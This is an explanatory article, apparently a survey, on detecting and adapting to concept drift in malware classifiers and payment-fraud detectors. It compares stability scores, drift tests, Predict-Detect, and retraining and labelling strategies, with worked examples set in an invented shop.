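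A statistical test then checks whether chance could easily have produced the difference. The feature gets +1 if it significantly favours malware, −1 if it significantly favours harmless programs and 0 if neither is clear. Call this value a in the training data and b in the next batch. For d features, the stability score is

β = (1/d) × sum over features of (a × b − u)

where u is 1 if exactly one of a and b is zero, and 0 otherwise. A feature therefore adds one if it keeps its direction. It subtracts one if it reverses or if its direction is significant in only one of the two periods. A feature with no clear direction in either period adds nothing, but still counts in the average.

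Here is the calculation for five invented features of Android apps. In each pair of percentages, the first is the share of malware that has the feature, and the second is the share of harmless apps that have it.

| Feature | Training data | Next quarter | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 40%, 5% | 35%, 5% | Malware both times | +1 |
| Asks the user for a rating | 10%, 40% | 12%, 41% | Harmless both times | +1 |
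| Reads the phone's ID number | 50%, 20% | 15%, 25% | Malware, then harmless | −1 |
| Contacts a certain advertising server | 20%, 8% | 8.5%, 8% | Malware, then unclear | −1 |
| Uses the camera | 15%, 15% | 15%, 15% | Unclear both times | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0, so the score is 0. Five features like the camera would also score 0, even though none of them had changed and a detector could not have used any of them.

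The phone's ID number and the advertising server each subtract one, but relying on the ID number would do more damage. A detector that still treats reading it as a sign of malware has the direction wrong, because reading it now suggests that an app is benign. The advertising server, by contrast, has become an almost worthless signal.

A feature can also lose most of its value without changing the score. When the fraudsters in the invented shop moved to recognised devices, 70% of frauds had the flag, compared with 90% of honest payments. That difference is still far too large to be due to chance, so the flag keeps its direction and contributes +1.

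The opposite error can occur because batches differ in size. Minnei and colleagues trained on 75,000 Android apps and had another 137,500 in ten quarterly batches of about 13,750 each. Suppose a rare feature always appears in 1.5% of malware and 1% of harmless apps, and one app in ten is malicious. The difference would be clearly significant in the training data but would more often than not fail the test in a quarterly batch. The feature would then subtract one even though it had not changed.

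### What the score has to do with detection

Minnei and colleagues compared the score with detectors' F1 and found a correlation of 0.58 on Android apps and 0.72 on the EMBER Windows programs. In a straight-line fit, the score therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in F1 on the Android data and half on the Windows data. Programs that keep their old associations are generally easier for a detector to classify, but the researchers note that similar scores can go with different F1 values.

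These correlations combine results from four ways of updating a detector, ranging from no retraining to retraining on every new label. The Android correlation therefore uses about 40 points from only ten quarters. Detectors without retraining tended to have both low scores and low F1, while full retraining gave the highest of both. Part of the correlation therefore comes from differences between the updating methods and would exist even if neither measure followed changes between quarters.

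The Windows figure has another weakness. Minnei and colleagues combined the 2017 and 2018 releases of EMBER, whose creators sampled files differently for each. The switch between releases could lower the score and F1 together, which would strengthen the correlation for reasons that have little to do with how malware normally changes.

The losses were large. With false alarms fixed at 1% of harmless programs, a Windows detector trained only on the first month caught an average of 57% of later malware, compared with 87% for one retrained monthly on all labels. On Android, the same type of model caught 72% without retraining and 83% with it. But the retrained detectors were also trained on more data, so these gaps overstate the effect of age. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training their old and new detectors on three months of data each.

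Calculating the stability score requires labels for the new batch, and anyone with those labels can measure F1 directly. The score is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for warning. An analyst can investigate the features that subtracted one from the score, whereas a fall in F1 does not show which features are responsible.

In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) score features of network traffic without using labels, by how little the distribution of their values changes. They acknowledge that a feature can score well even when its relation to attacks changes. The recognised-device flag would score very well, because its overall frequency barely changed.

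Minnei and colleagues' score is calculated one feature at a time, so it can miss a change in what features indicate in combination. For example, malware might always have both or neither of two features, while harmless apps have exactly one. If each feature appears in half the apps in each class, neither alone distinguishes malware from harmless apps. If the classes then swapped patterns, both features would still contribute 0 to the score, but a detector that had learned the combination would go from always right to always wrong.

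The score also can't be used to tell who caused a change. It would fall in the same way whether malware authors stopped calling getDeviceId to avoid a detector or because Android had withdrawn it.

### Comparing the rules that detectors learn

Rules can capture combinations of features. For example, a rule might classify a program as malware if its contents look scrambled and it loads a certain library. Researchers can learn one set of rules from early data and another from later data, then compare them.

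Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, did this for the six largest families in EMBER2024, a newer collection of Windows files. They discarded about 10% of the files because the dates inside them looked unreliable, then trained small decision trees on two-month periods, using ten features, and extracted the rules.

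Their most successful measures compare how much the rules depend on each feature. Each rule is worth one point, split equally among its conditions. Suppose one rule mentions scrambled contents and a library, and another mentions the library and a file warning. The library gets half the total, and each of the others gets a quarter. If the next period's rules mention only scrambled contents and the warning, the library's share falls to zero, so the analyst knows which feature to examine.

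Kalný and colleagues then tested whether changes in the rules correlated with changes in accuracy in the following period. When the trees distinguished one malware family from another, the best measure had an average correlation of 0.42, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 across families. When they distinguished a family from harmless programs, the strongest average correlation was −0.22, and the same measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. Malware detectors perform the second task, where an alarm based on these measures would be unreliable.

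Unlike the stability score, these measures also miss reversals in a feature's meaning, because they count how often rules mention the feature without recording which value indicates malware. If "has the library" used to indicate malware and "lacks the library" now does, the library's share stays the same. Kalný and colleagues also measured how often two sets of rules gave the same verdict, which should reveal such a reversal, but this measure was not among their best predictors of accuracy.

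Rules are easier to read than most models only if the features have understandable names. Several of the ten features in this study are numbered groups into which a program sorts many different pieces of text. An analyst might learn that library group 3 had become more important without knowing which library was responsible.

Such methods are also hard to test on real malware because nobody knows exactly when a family changed. Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, avoided this problem by creating the change themselves. They used a program that alters malware, for instance by adding harmless data or renaming parts of the file, until a detector trained on EMBER no longer recognises it.

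Researchers learned one set of rules from the original files of six malware families and another from the altered files, then measured how often the two sets of rules disagreed. For comparison, they did the same with two random halves of the original files. Their method judged that a family had changed if the disagreement exceeded a threshold. It was correct in 92% of 480 trials, but wrong in more than a fifth of the trials for the DCRat family.

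In this experiment, the researchers knew that evasion had caused the change only because they had made the altered files to evade a detector. The rules would also differ if a malware author had switched to new programming tools. The threshold was halfway between the average disagreement for unchanged files and the average for altered ones, so a security team would need examples of altered files before it could set the threshold.

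## Can the change be noticed before labels arrive?

Labels for payment fraud can take weeks or months to arrive, so fraud teams would like to detect from the payments alone that a feature has changed its meaning, but sometimes this is impossible. Suppose the invented shop again has 10,000 payments, including 100 frauds, ten of which come from recognised devices. In the next period, 100 more frauds replace 100 honest payments. The new fraudsters imitate honest customers perfectly, so 90 of the new frauds have the recognised-device flag.

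| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payments with the flag | 8,920 | 8,920 |
| Frauds with the flag | 10 | 100 |
| Fraud among flagged payments | 0.11% | 1.12% |
| Fraud among unflagged payments | 8.3% | 9.3% |

A flagged payment is now ten times as risky, but the number of flagged payments is the same. A test that uses only the flags has the same data in both periods, so it will raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed. A larger sample or a better test would not help, because the periods differ only in their labels.

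*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, uses the usual terms "real drift" for a change in P(y|x) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(x). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that only virtual drift or a mixture of the two can be detected without labels. Label-free methods therefore rely on P(x) and P(y|x) changing together, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out, and they fail when the input data stay the same.

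Unless fraudsters imitate honest customers very well, they leave some trace, but it can be tiny. When 60 of the original 100 fraudsters moved to recognised devices, the flag's overall frequency rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A shop comparing two periods of 10,000 payments would find a rise of that size statistically significant only about 28% of the time. With a million payments in each period, the shop would almost certainly detect the rise, but it would also detect similarly small changes in how honest customers shop.

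### Watching the detector's errors

According to *STUDD* (2021), the vast majority of drift detectors track how well a model predicts and raise an alarm when its performance drops significantly. They can detect a change in P(y|x) even if P(x) stays the same, but they have to wait for labels to measure performance.

One of the best-known drift detectors is DDM (drift detection method), which *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) credits to Gama and colleagues (2004). DDM tracks the running error rate and its standard deviation, and stores both values from the point where their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current sum exceeds the stored error rate by two stored standard deviations, and an alarm at three. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results, splits it at different points, and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If they differ by more than chance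 would explain, ADWIN discards the older part, so the window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

Both can miss the fraudsters' move to recognised devices if they track the overall error rate. Suppose the shop's detector classifies every unflagged payment as fraud and every flagged one as honest. Before the move it makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 payments, 990 of them false alarms and ten missed frauds. Afterwards it makes 1,060. If the shop ran DDM for one period before the move and one after, with immediate labels for every payment, the expected error rates would trigger neither a warning nor an alarm.

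The result is very different if the shop applies DDM only to the frauds. The share the detector misses has jumped from 10% to 70%, so DDM would typically raise an alarm after about 11 more frauds. But the shop learns about missed frauds mainly from disputes, so the alarm would still come weeks late. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays When Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, which studies financial systems, criticises earlier research on drift detectors for omitting such delays.

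A rise in errors is also an imperfect sign that a feature has changed meaning. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, found that many leading error-based detectors miss too many changes and raise too many false alarms. They consider label-free methods a promising addition.

### Traces in combinations of features

Attackers who copy one feature often fail to copy everything that normally goes with it. Suppose all frauds in the shop go to a new delivery address, and so do 2% of honest payments, whether or not those payments carry the flag. The original 60 fraudsters then move to recognised devices.

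| Payments with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised device | 8,920 | 8,980 |
| New address | 298 | 298 |
| Recognised device and new address | 188 | 248 |

The number of recognised devices rises by less than 1% and the number of new addresses doesn't change, but the two occur together a third more often, an increase of 60. Two counts of this size typically differ by about 20 through chance alone, so the increase would stand out.

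This is consistent with the limit on unlabelled data, because the combination is part of P(x) once the shop records both features. Recording more features can reveal a change that is invisible in a smaller set. The change here would remain invisible if the fraudsters also used delivery addresses with a history of honest orders.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare two sets of data, would miss the combination if the shop applied it to one feature at a time. For each possible value, the test compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new ones and reports the largest gap. That gap is 0.6 percentage points for the flag and zero for the address. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) describe a known weakness of feature-by-feature tests, which is that they ignore changes in how features relate to each other.

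Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole cases. It needs a measure of similarity that is one for two identical cases and close to zero for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If both sets come from the same distribution, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, an analyst pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large.

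Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can respond to the combination of a recognised device and a new address, but the response is weak when fraud is rare. If only the fraudsters change their behaviour, the MMD between old and new payments equals the MMD between old and new frauds multiplied by the share of payments that are fraudulent. At 1% fraud, the MMD is therefore a hundredth as large, and the test would need roughly 10,000 times as many payments as it would need frauds to compare frauds alone.

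Both tests also respond to harmless changes, such as a new phone model or a redesigned payment page. *Request-and-Reverify* calls false alarms the major drawback of label-free detectors. Sethi and Kantardzic add that each one wastes labelling effort and that people eventually stop trusting the system.

### Looking for unfamiliar cases

Some drift detectors pick out individual cases that do not resemble the training data, so that people can inspect them. One is CADE, designed for security data. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain how it works in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A neural network compresses each program's features into a short list of numbers. It is trained to place programs of the same class close together and different classes far apart, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the original features. CADE then measures how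 far a new program lies from the centre of each class, and treats it as drifting if it is far from all of them.

*Transcending Transcend* proposed Transcendent, a method that measures how well a program fits the class the detector has chosen for it. The program's credibility is the share of training programs in that class that are at least as unusual as it is. Its confidence is one minus the highest such share among the other classes. Yang and colleagues multiply the two and send the programs with the lowest scores to analysts. A program with a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.38. With a credibility of 0.02 and the same confidence, it would score 0.019, and an analyst would be much more likely to check it.

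These methods are much better suited to detecting a new malware family with an unusual structure than a familiar feature value that has become riskier. A fraudster who pays from a recognised device falls, on that feature, into the most ordinary group of customers. The better he imitates them in other ways, the closer he gets to the centre of the honest class.

### Automatic retraining on malware

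*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether label-free drift detectors could be used to decide when to retrain classifiers that tell malware families apart. The study used 23,190 Android programs from five families, dated between 2005 and 2020, and split each family's programs, in date order, into batches of 50.

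The study compared three drift detectors. The first used MMD to compare each batch with the previous one. The second used a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around typical cases. It counted how many programs in the next batch fell outside the boundary and signalled drift if the ratio of outsiders to insiders changed by more than a set amount. The third grouped the programs of two neighbouring batches into clusters, measured how compact and well separated the clusters were, and signalled drift if that measure changed sharply when the detector moved forward one batch.

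The table gives average results for the neural-network classifier, with a middle setting for each drift detector that balanced accuracy against retraining.

| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| When MMD signalled drift | 93.8% | 69% |
| When clustering signalled drift | 94.8% | 58% |
| When the one-class model signalled drift | 94.9% | 65% |
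| At every batch | 96.7% | None |

All three came close to the accuracy of constant retraining with less than half of the work. But each drift detector examined programs from a single family that the researchers had already identified. This made changes easier to detect than they would be in use, where harmless programs and other families would dilute them.

The savings are in computing, not in labels. Each retraining used labels for the first 30 programs in a batch, and the classifier was tested on the remaining 20 as though those labels had arrived at once. The comparison does not include a classifier retrained at every third batch, which would have saved about as much computing, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right moments to retrain and how much from retraining fairly often.

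The accuracy figures are optimistic too. Because the batches were small, Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the programs they used for testing, and they describe the results as an upper bound on performance. They also picked the middle setting for each drift detector after seeing how every setting performed.

### A second model that attackers cannot probe

In the shop, the combination of a recognised device and a new address revealed the fraudsters. A team would not usually know in advance which combination to watch. Sethi and Kantardzic propose a method called Predict-Detect that watches for conflicts between two groups of features. It works as follows:

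1. Rank the features by how well each separates honest from malicious training cases, then deal them out alternately to two groups, so that both groups get some of the best.
2. Train a prediction model on one group and a detection model on the other. Only the prediction model decides what happens to a case.
3. Use the training data to measure how often the two models normally disagree, how much this varies and how accurate the predictions are.
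4. For each new case, record whether the models disagree, and keep a running average that gives recent cases more weight.
5. If the average moves too far from its normal level, ask people to label the next batch of cases. The limit was three standard deviations in the main experiments.
6. If accuracy on that batch has dropped significantly, retrain both models on it. Otherwise, treat the alarm as false.

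The method hides how much each feature matters, but not the features themselves. Suppose honest cases have both of two features and malicious cases have neither. If the detector uses both, an attacker who tests it for long enough learns to supply both, and his cases become identical to honest ones. If the detector uses only the first, he cannot learn from testing it that the second matters. Some of his cases will probably have the first feature without the second, and the two models will disagree about them.

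This argument assumes that attackers learn from the detector's decisions. Predict-Detect should therefore work best against attackers who change only what they need to, and worst against those who imitate legitimate cases in full, such as phishers who copy a bank's entire page.

### How well Predict-Detect worked

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the method on four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots, handwritten digits and the UCI phishing data. None contained real adversarial drift, so the researchers generated it. A program tested the prediction model, found cases that the model accepted and produced many variations on them. It discarded cases that seemed likely to fall where the model was uncertain. The remaining attacks then replaced the original malicious cases in the stream, while the legitimate cases stayed the same.

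For comparison, the researchers included MD3, their earlier label-free method, which raises an alarm when a model is uncertain about more cases than usual. They also included a detector that tracked errors using immediate labels for every case. These are the results on the phishing data, averaged over ten runs for each stream.

| Method | Accuracy, one attack | Cases labelled | Accuracy, five attacks | Cases labelled |
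|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 68.9% | 0% | 50.7% | 0% |
| MD3 | 68.5% | 0% | 62.4% | 2% |
| Predict-Detect, same feature groups | 90.1% | 4.2% | 93.1% | 6% |
| Predict-Detect, new feature groups | 91.3% | 2.5% | 94.7% | 5% |
| Error tracking with all labels | 93.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |

MD3 failed because the simulated attackers avoided the uncertain region. Predict-Detect found the attacks on all four datasets and came close to the accuracy of full labelling. Reassigning the features to groups after each attack gave slightly better accuracy than keeping the same groups, but it exposes previously hidden features. An attacker could eventually discover most of them by combining what they learned over several rounds.

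Sethi and Kantardzic report that the method needs labels for less than 6% of cases on average. In the streams with five attacks, the average was 5% with new feature groups and 6% with the same ones, and the highest was 7%. These percentages depend mostly on how often the researchers scheduled an attack. Each stream had 100,000 cases and each alarm led to 1,000 labels, so five alarms required labels for 5% of cases.

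The main experiments also made the attacks easy to notice, because half of all cases were malicious. In the invented shop, suppose the prediction model uses the device flag and the detection model uses the delivery address. Out of 10,000 payments in a period, the models disagree about 1,158 before the fraudsters change tactics and 1,218 afterwards. That rise is slightly less than two standard deviations, so it would not reach the limit of three.

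The shop could do better by counting only the payments that the prediction model accepts and the detection model would reject. These rise from 188 to 248, an increase of more than four standard deviations. Most of the 1,158 disagreements come from honest customers with a new device and an old address, and their number does not change.

Hiding features by keeping them out of the decisions lowers accuracy. On the phishing data, a simple model with all the features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two models that each used half the features was 92.1% accurate. On a spam dataset, the loss was only 0.3 points. When Sethi and Kantardzic hid only 10%, accuracy aside, false alarms became more common on two of the four datasets. They recommend hiding between a quarter and a half of the important features.

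A fraud team would also have to let through some frauds it could have stopped. If the delivery address alone would have exposed a payment as fraudulent, leaving that feature out of the decision means approving the payment. In return, the team gets earlier warning of the next attack. That warning is more useful when attacks are large and sudden than when fraud changes slowly.

### How attackers can defeat a drift detector

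An attacker who can study a fraud detector may also be able to work around the system that monitors it. Most drift detectors compare a recent window of data with an older reference window. Hinder and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, this comparison misses a change in P(x) exactly when the two windows in every pair compared have the same average distribution, regardless of how the distribution changes within each window.

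Suppose a shop uses one month as a fixed reference, and 1% of each day's payments that month are of some unusual kind. After that month, these payments come only on Sundays, when they make up 7% of the day's payments. If the shop has the same number of payments every day, any seven-day window contains one Sunday and still averages 1%, so a detector that compares seven-day windows with the reference month will never raise an alarm.

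Which changes the detector misses depends on the windows it compares. If both windows are a week long and move forward together, the detector can respond when the Sunday pattern begins, but not while it continues. If the reference window grows to include all past data, the detector misses only changes within the initial reference period. Using several detectors with different windows helps, because a change then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it.

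Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, running each combination of stream and windows 500 times. The results matched the theory in all but one combination. They caution that such patterns may be unstable in practice. A fraudster would have to know the length of the windows and control the timing of many payments, which would be hard for criminals who don't coordinate.

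The same mathematics can reduce false alarms. Hinder and colleagues monitored pressure in a water network to find leaks. Their one-day windows detected the change in water use at weekends, while one-week windows mainly detected the leak. A shop could use one-week windows to avoid flagging normal weekend shopping, but it would also miss fraud that followed a steady weekly pattern.

Detectors of unfamiliar cases also have weaknesses. Yang and colleagues simulated attacks on a malware classifier paired with one of two drift detectors, CADE or Transcendent. An attack succeeded only if the classifier accepted the altered program and the detector did not rank it among the most unfamiliar programs, which analysts inspected. Some changes that worked well against the classifier made programs look more unusual to CADE, so they succeeded less often against the two together. The same changes could be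 more successful against Transcendent. A drift detector can therefore add protection, but a good result for one does not show that another will work as well.

The simulated analysts also checked a relatively large share of the programs. In most experiments they inspected 500, which was 8% of one month's collection and 12% of the other's. The card investigators in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study could check only a tiny fraction of each day's payments. With so few checks, an attacker could look somewhat unusual and still avoid one.

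### Random checks of approved payments

A shop can get some labels early by having reviewers check a random sample of the payments it would otherwise approve unseen. This measures the fraud rate among those payments directly, so it works even if fraudulent payments look exactly like honest ones to the detector. The reviewers do need a way to learn the truth that isn't available to the detector, such as calling the customer.

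Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 flagged payments and recognise every fraud among them. The shop wants to know whether the fraud rate is still 0.11% or has risen to 0.78%, as it did when the 60 fraudsters moved. It raises an alarm if the reviewers find at least four frauds.

| True fraud rate | Expected frauds in 1,000 checks | Chance of finding at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1.1 | 3% |
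| 0.78% | 7.8 | 95% |

With 550 checks and an alarm at three frauds, the shop still has about an 80% chance of noticing the change. If reviewers recognise only half of the frauds, the shop needs twice as many checks for the same results.

Reviewers already examine the 1,080 unflagged payments in a period of 10,000, so a thousand more checks would nearly double their work. Where fraud is rarer, far more checks are needed. At Ireland's fraud rate, a hundredth of the shop's, a bank would need about 100,000.

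The shop can save most of this effort by checking only flagged payments with a new delivery address, where the fraud rate rises from 5% to 28% when the fraudsters move. Thirty of these checks, with an alarm at five frauds, would be about as reliable as 1,000 random ones. But this works only if the fraudsters still use new addresses. If they have copied that feature as well, the reviewers will find fewer frauds among these payments, and the shop may conclude that it is safer.

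A team can guard against this by dividing its checks between suspicious cases and random ones. After an alarm, Sethi and Kantardzic used up to half of their labels on cases where their two models disagreed, and chose the rest at random from the remaining cases. In an artificial stream with 5% malicious cases and 25 labels after an alarm, 48% of the labelled cases were malicious, compared with 4% when they chose all 25 at random. F1 over the whole stream was 0.84 instead of 0.66. The random labels find few attacks, but only they can reveal fraud that both models classify as legitimate.

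Random checks are least useful for scams in which the customer makes the payment herself, because she will tell a reviewer who calls that she meant to make it.

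## How should a detector be updated?

A detector refitted on old and new labels together can underestimate a risk that has recently risen. Suppose the invented shop has nine months of payments from before the fraudsters moved to recognised devices and one month from afterwards, all correctly labelled. The nine old months contain 80,280 payments with the recognised-device flag, of which 90 are fraudulent. The new month adds 8,980, of which 70 are fraudulent. The combined data contain 160 frauds in 89,260 flagged payments, so the retrained detector estimates the risk at 0.18%, although the true risk is now 0.78%.

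The estimate for unflagged payments is also out of date, at 7.8% instead of 2.9%. If the fraudsters keep to their new method and the shop adds one month of data at a time, it will take 16 months of new data for this estimate to fall below the 5% threshold for review. The shop has plenty of labels, all correct, but most describe a relation that no longer holds.

### Dropping old data or giving it less weight

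A sliding window keeps only the most recent data. Weighting by age keeps all the data but gives older cases less weight, for instance by halving the weight of all existing data whenever a new month arrives. The table shows the estimated fraud rate among flagged payments, which should be 0.78%, as new months are added.

| Training data | One new month | Two | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.18% | 0.23% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
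| Last three months | 0.34% | 0.56% | 0.78% | 0.78% |
| Weight halved every month | 0.45% | 0.61% | 0.70% | 0.77% |
| Last month only | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.78% |

The last row looks best because the table leaves out random variation. Before the fraudsters moved, the flagged payments included an average of ten frauds a month, but the number would usually vary between four and 17. A detector trained on one month would therefore put the risk anywhere from 0.04% to 0.19%, even though nothing was changing. A three-month window is steadier. Halving the weights every month leaves about as much random error and reacts faster at first, but it takes longer to get rid of the last of the old data.

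The table also depends on labels arriving as soon as the month ends. If they took two months to arrive, every row would start two months later.

The best window length depends on how often fraudsters will change their methods, which the shop cannot know. ADWIN, the drift detector that shortens its window after a change, doesn't need a length fixed in advance, but it can only respond to changes that show up in what it monitors. Following the latest data closely can also make a detector's weights swing back and forth as people respond to each new version.

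### When an old tactic returns

Dropping old data hurts detection if fraudsters go back to an old method. Suppose the shop's device-recognition service finds a way to block copied fingerprints, the fraudsters return to unrecognised devices for a year, and then a new copying tool appears. A three-month window contains nothing from the earlier copying period, and the full history has that data mixed with everything else.

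An ensemble combines predictions from several models, often trained on different periods, and usually gives more weight to models that have been accurate lately. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, note that storing models from past conditions can speed up recovery when those conditions return.

In the shop, a few labels would be enough to choose between stored models. One model comes from a period when 10% of frauds carried the flag, and the other from a period when 70% did. If four of the next five confirmed frauds carry it, that result is 800 times as likely under the second model as under the first. Five frauds would be far too few to estimate from scratch the new share of frauds that carry the flag.

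This works only if the five frauds are typical. If reviewers check only unflagged payments, all the frauds they confirm will lack the flag, and the shop will choose the wrong model. The stored model also reflects how honest customers behaved at the time, which may have changed since.

Some evidence suggests that old signals return in malware. In *Fast & Furious*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) tracked which words were common enough in Android apps to serve as features. Terms for receiving text messages, the name "facebook" and the name of Amazon's cloud service all dropped out of the feature list and came back several times. The researchers attribute this to waves of attacks, in which Google or Amazon blocks a method and attackers find a way around the block.

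That explanation is plausible, but the list included only the 100 most frequent words in each category, so a word near the cut-off could drop out and return after small changes in frequency. A word that returns also may not indicate malware as strongly as it did before.

### Is it better to discard old data?

Ceschin and colleagues compared retraining on all past data with a method that discards old data after an alarm. They used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN (about 129,000 apps) and a subset of AndroZoo (about 284,000).

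The full-history detector was retrained every month on all earlier apps. The other learned from each app right after classifying it, while a drift detector monitored the results. When the drift detector gave a warning, the system started setting apps aside. If the warning turned into an alarm, the system trained a new classifier on those apps alone. With drift detectors that have no warning level, such as ADWIN, it trained the new classifier on the data remaining in the detector's window.

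With a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, full-history retraining had an F1 (out of 100) of 80.0 on DREBIN and 11.4 on AndroZoo. Discarding data with ADWIN raised these to 84.4 and 75.1. The comparison is uneven, so even the large gain on AndroZoo is not decisive. The system that discarded data received a correct label after every app, while the full-history system received labels only at the end of each month. The test periods also differed. The monthly results the paper describes for AndroZoo run from January 2017 to March 2019, whereas the system that discarded data started after the first month of data, and most of the apps date from 2016.

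In tests repeated from ten starting points, the random forest trained on the full history did best on DREBIN and worst on AndroZoo, so discarding old data does not always improve a detector.

Old data do little harm if the model can distinguish new cases from old ones. Suppose every copied fingerprint in the shop came with a browser version that had not existed before. A flexible model could learn a high fraud rate for that version, and the data from the nine old months would not lower it. Adding data fails when the new frauds have the same recorded features as the old honest payments, which is what fraudsters aim for.

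### Should the list of features change too?

Ceschin and colleagues tested whether a detector should get a new list of words after each alarm or keep the old list and update only the classifier. They recommend changing both the list and the classifier, but Chen and colleagues had earlier found that new features made almost no difference to retrained malware detectors.

The detailed results differ less than the conclusions. Ceschin and colleagues made the comparison in 16 cases, combining two types of classifier, four drift detectors and two datasets. A new word list raised F1 in ten cases and lowered it in six. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 9.2, with a median gain of 0.4. A list of 100 words per category probably also goes out of date faster than the 20,000 features that Chen and colleagues used.

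The paper's abstract reports much larger improvements, of 22 points on DREBIN and nearly nine on AndroZoo, over DroidEvolver, the detector that retrains on its own predictions. The researchers had to reconstruct DroidEvolver because the original program would not run. Their own system used correct labels throughout, so the abstract's figures reflect the value of labels more than the value of new words.

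### Choosing which cases to label

Analysts can rarely label every new case. In active learning, a program selects a small number of new cases for them to label, and the detector retrains on those.

In the study that produced their stability score for features, Minnei and colleagues also tested several ways of selecting cases. They updated a random forest monthly for Windows malware and quarterly for Android, keeping all earlier training data and still fixing false alarms at 1%.

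The simplest methods choose the cases the model is least certain about for labelling. A method called BADGE selects cases that would change the model a lot and that differ from one another. The table gives the average F1 when analysts labelled 1% or 10% of each new batch.

| Cases labelled | Windows, 1% | Windows, 10% | Android, 1% | Android, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.7 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
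| Most uncertain (by entropy) | 68.3 | 90.4 | 78.4 | 83.6 |
| BADGE | 78.3 | 90.3 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

Without retraining, F1 was 66.3 on Windows and 78.1 on Android. Retraining with all the labels raised it to 91.4 and 86.1. Using only a well-chosen tenth of the labels achieved nearly all of that improvement on Windows and about four fifths of it on Android.

Much of the Windows improvement did not depend on choosing the programs well, since labeling a random tenth of them already brought four fifths of it. Labeling a tenth is also a lot of work, because the Windows collection has about 62,500 programs a month and analysts would have to label more than 6,000 of them.

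With only 1% of the labels, choosing the Windows programs the detector was least certain about was much worse than choosing at random. Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small selection can be unrepresentative, for example if it consists mostly of outliers or of one class. On Android, where only a tenth of apps are malicious, random selection did no better than not updating the detector. A random 1% of a quarterly batch contains about 14 malicious apps, and at the fraud rates in card payments, a sample of that size would often contain no frauds.

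Uncertainty is a particularly poor guide to which payments to label when a feature's meaning has changed. The shop's old detector is less certain about unflagged payments, so analysts who relied on its uncertainty would label only those. They would never see the risk rise among flagged payments, where the detector is confident but wrong.

### Learning from the detector's own predictions

Pseudo-labelling avoids paying analysts to label new cases. The detector scores those cases, and the team treats the detector's most confident predictions as labels for the next round of training.

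In Minnei and colleagues' experiment, retraining on accepted predictions gave worse results than not retraining. On Windows, F1 was 66.3 without retraining and between 54.6 and 60.9 with it, depending on how many predictions they accepted and how they chose them. Accepting 60% or 80% of the predictions was worse than accepting 10% or 20%. On Android, the random forest's F1 fell by less, between 0.1 and 3.1 points.

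In the shop's case, the old detector puts the probability that a flagged payment is honest above 99.8%, so it labels all 8,980 flagged payments in the new month honest, including 70 frauds. Retraining on the nine old months and these labels lowers the estimated risk from 0.11% to 0.10%, whereas the true labels would have raised it to 0.18%. After nine such months of retraining the detector on its own labels, errors included, the estimate is 0.06%, about a fourteenth of the true rate.

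Researchers call this self-poisoning, and its effects can be much worse. In tests by Alam and colleagues, a type of random forest that learned from its own predictions ended up flagging an average of 92% of harmless Windows programs as malware.

Pseudo-labelling can still help if other features still identify the malicious cases. Suppose the shop also knows which delivery addresses fraudsters have used before, and those who moved to recognised devices still use them. The detector may then correctly label their payments as fraud despite the flag, and retraining on those labels will reduce the weight it gives the flag as evidence of honesty.

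Gradual change helps for a similar reason. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate around each other. The original model eventually misclassifies most points, but a model retrained on its own predictions after each small step can follow the rotation, because most of those predictions are still correct.

### Why did ADAPT do better?

Alam and colleagues developed a pseudo-labelling method called ADAPT and reached a much more favourable conclusion. The table gives average F1 for some of their results. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

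| Data and model | No updating | ADAPT | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 2019–21, random forest | 33.2 | 49.8 | 53.4 |
| Android 2019–21, XGBoost | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android 2012–18, random forest | 46.8 | 67.2 | 78.9 |
| Android 2012–18, XGBoost | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows 2018, random forest | 86.3 | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| Windows 2018, XGBoost | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |

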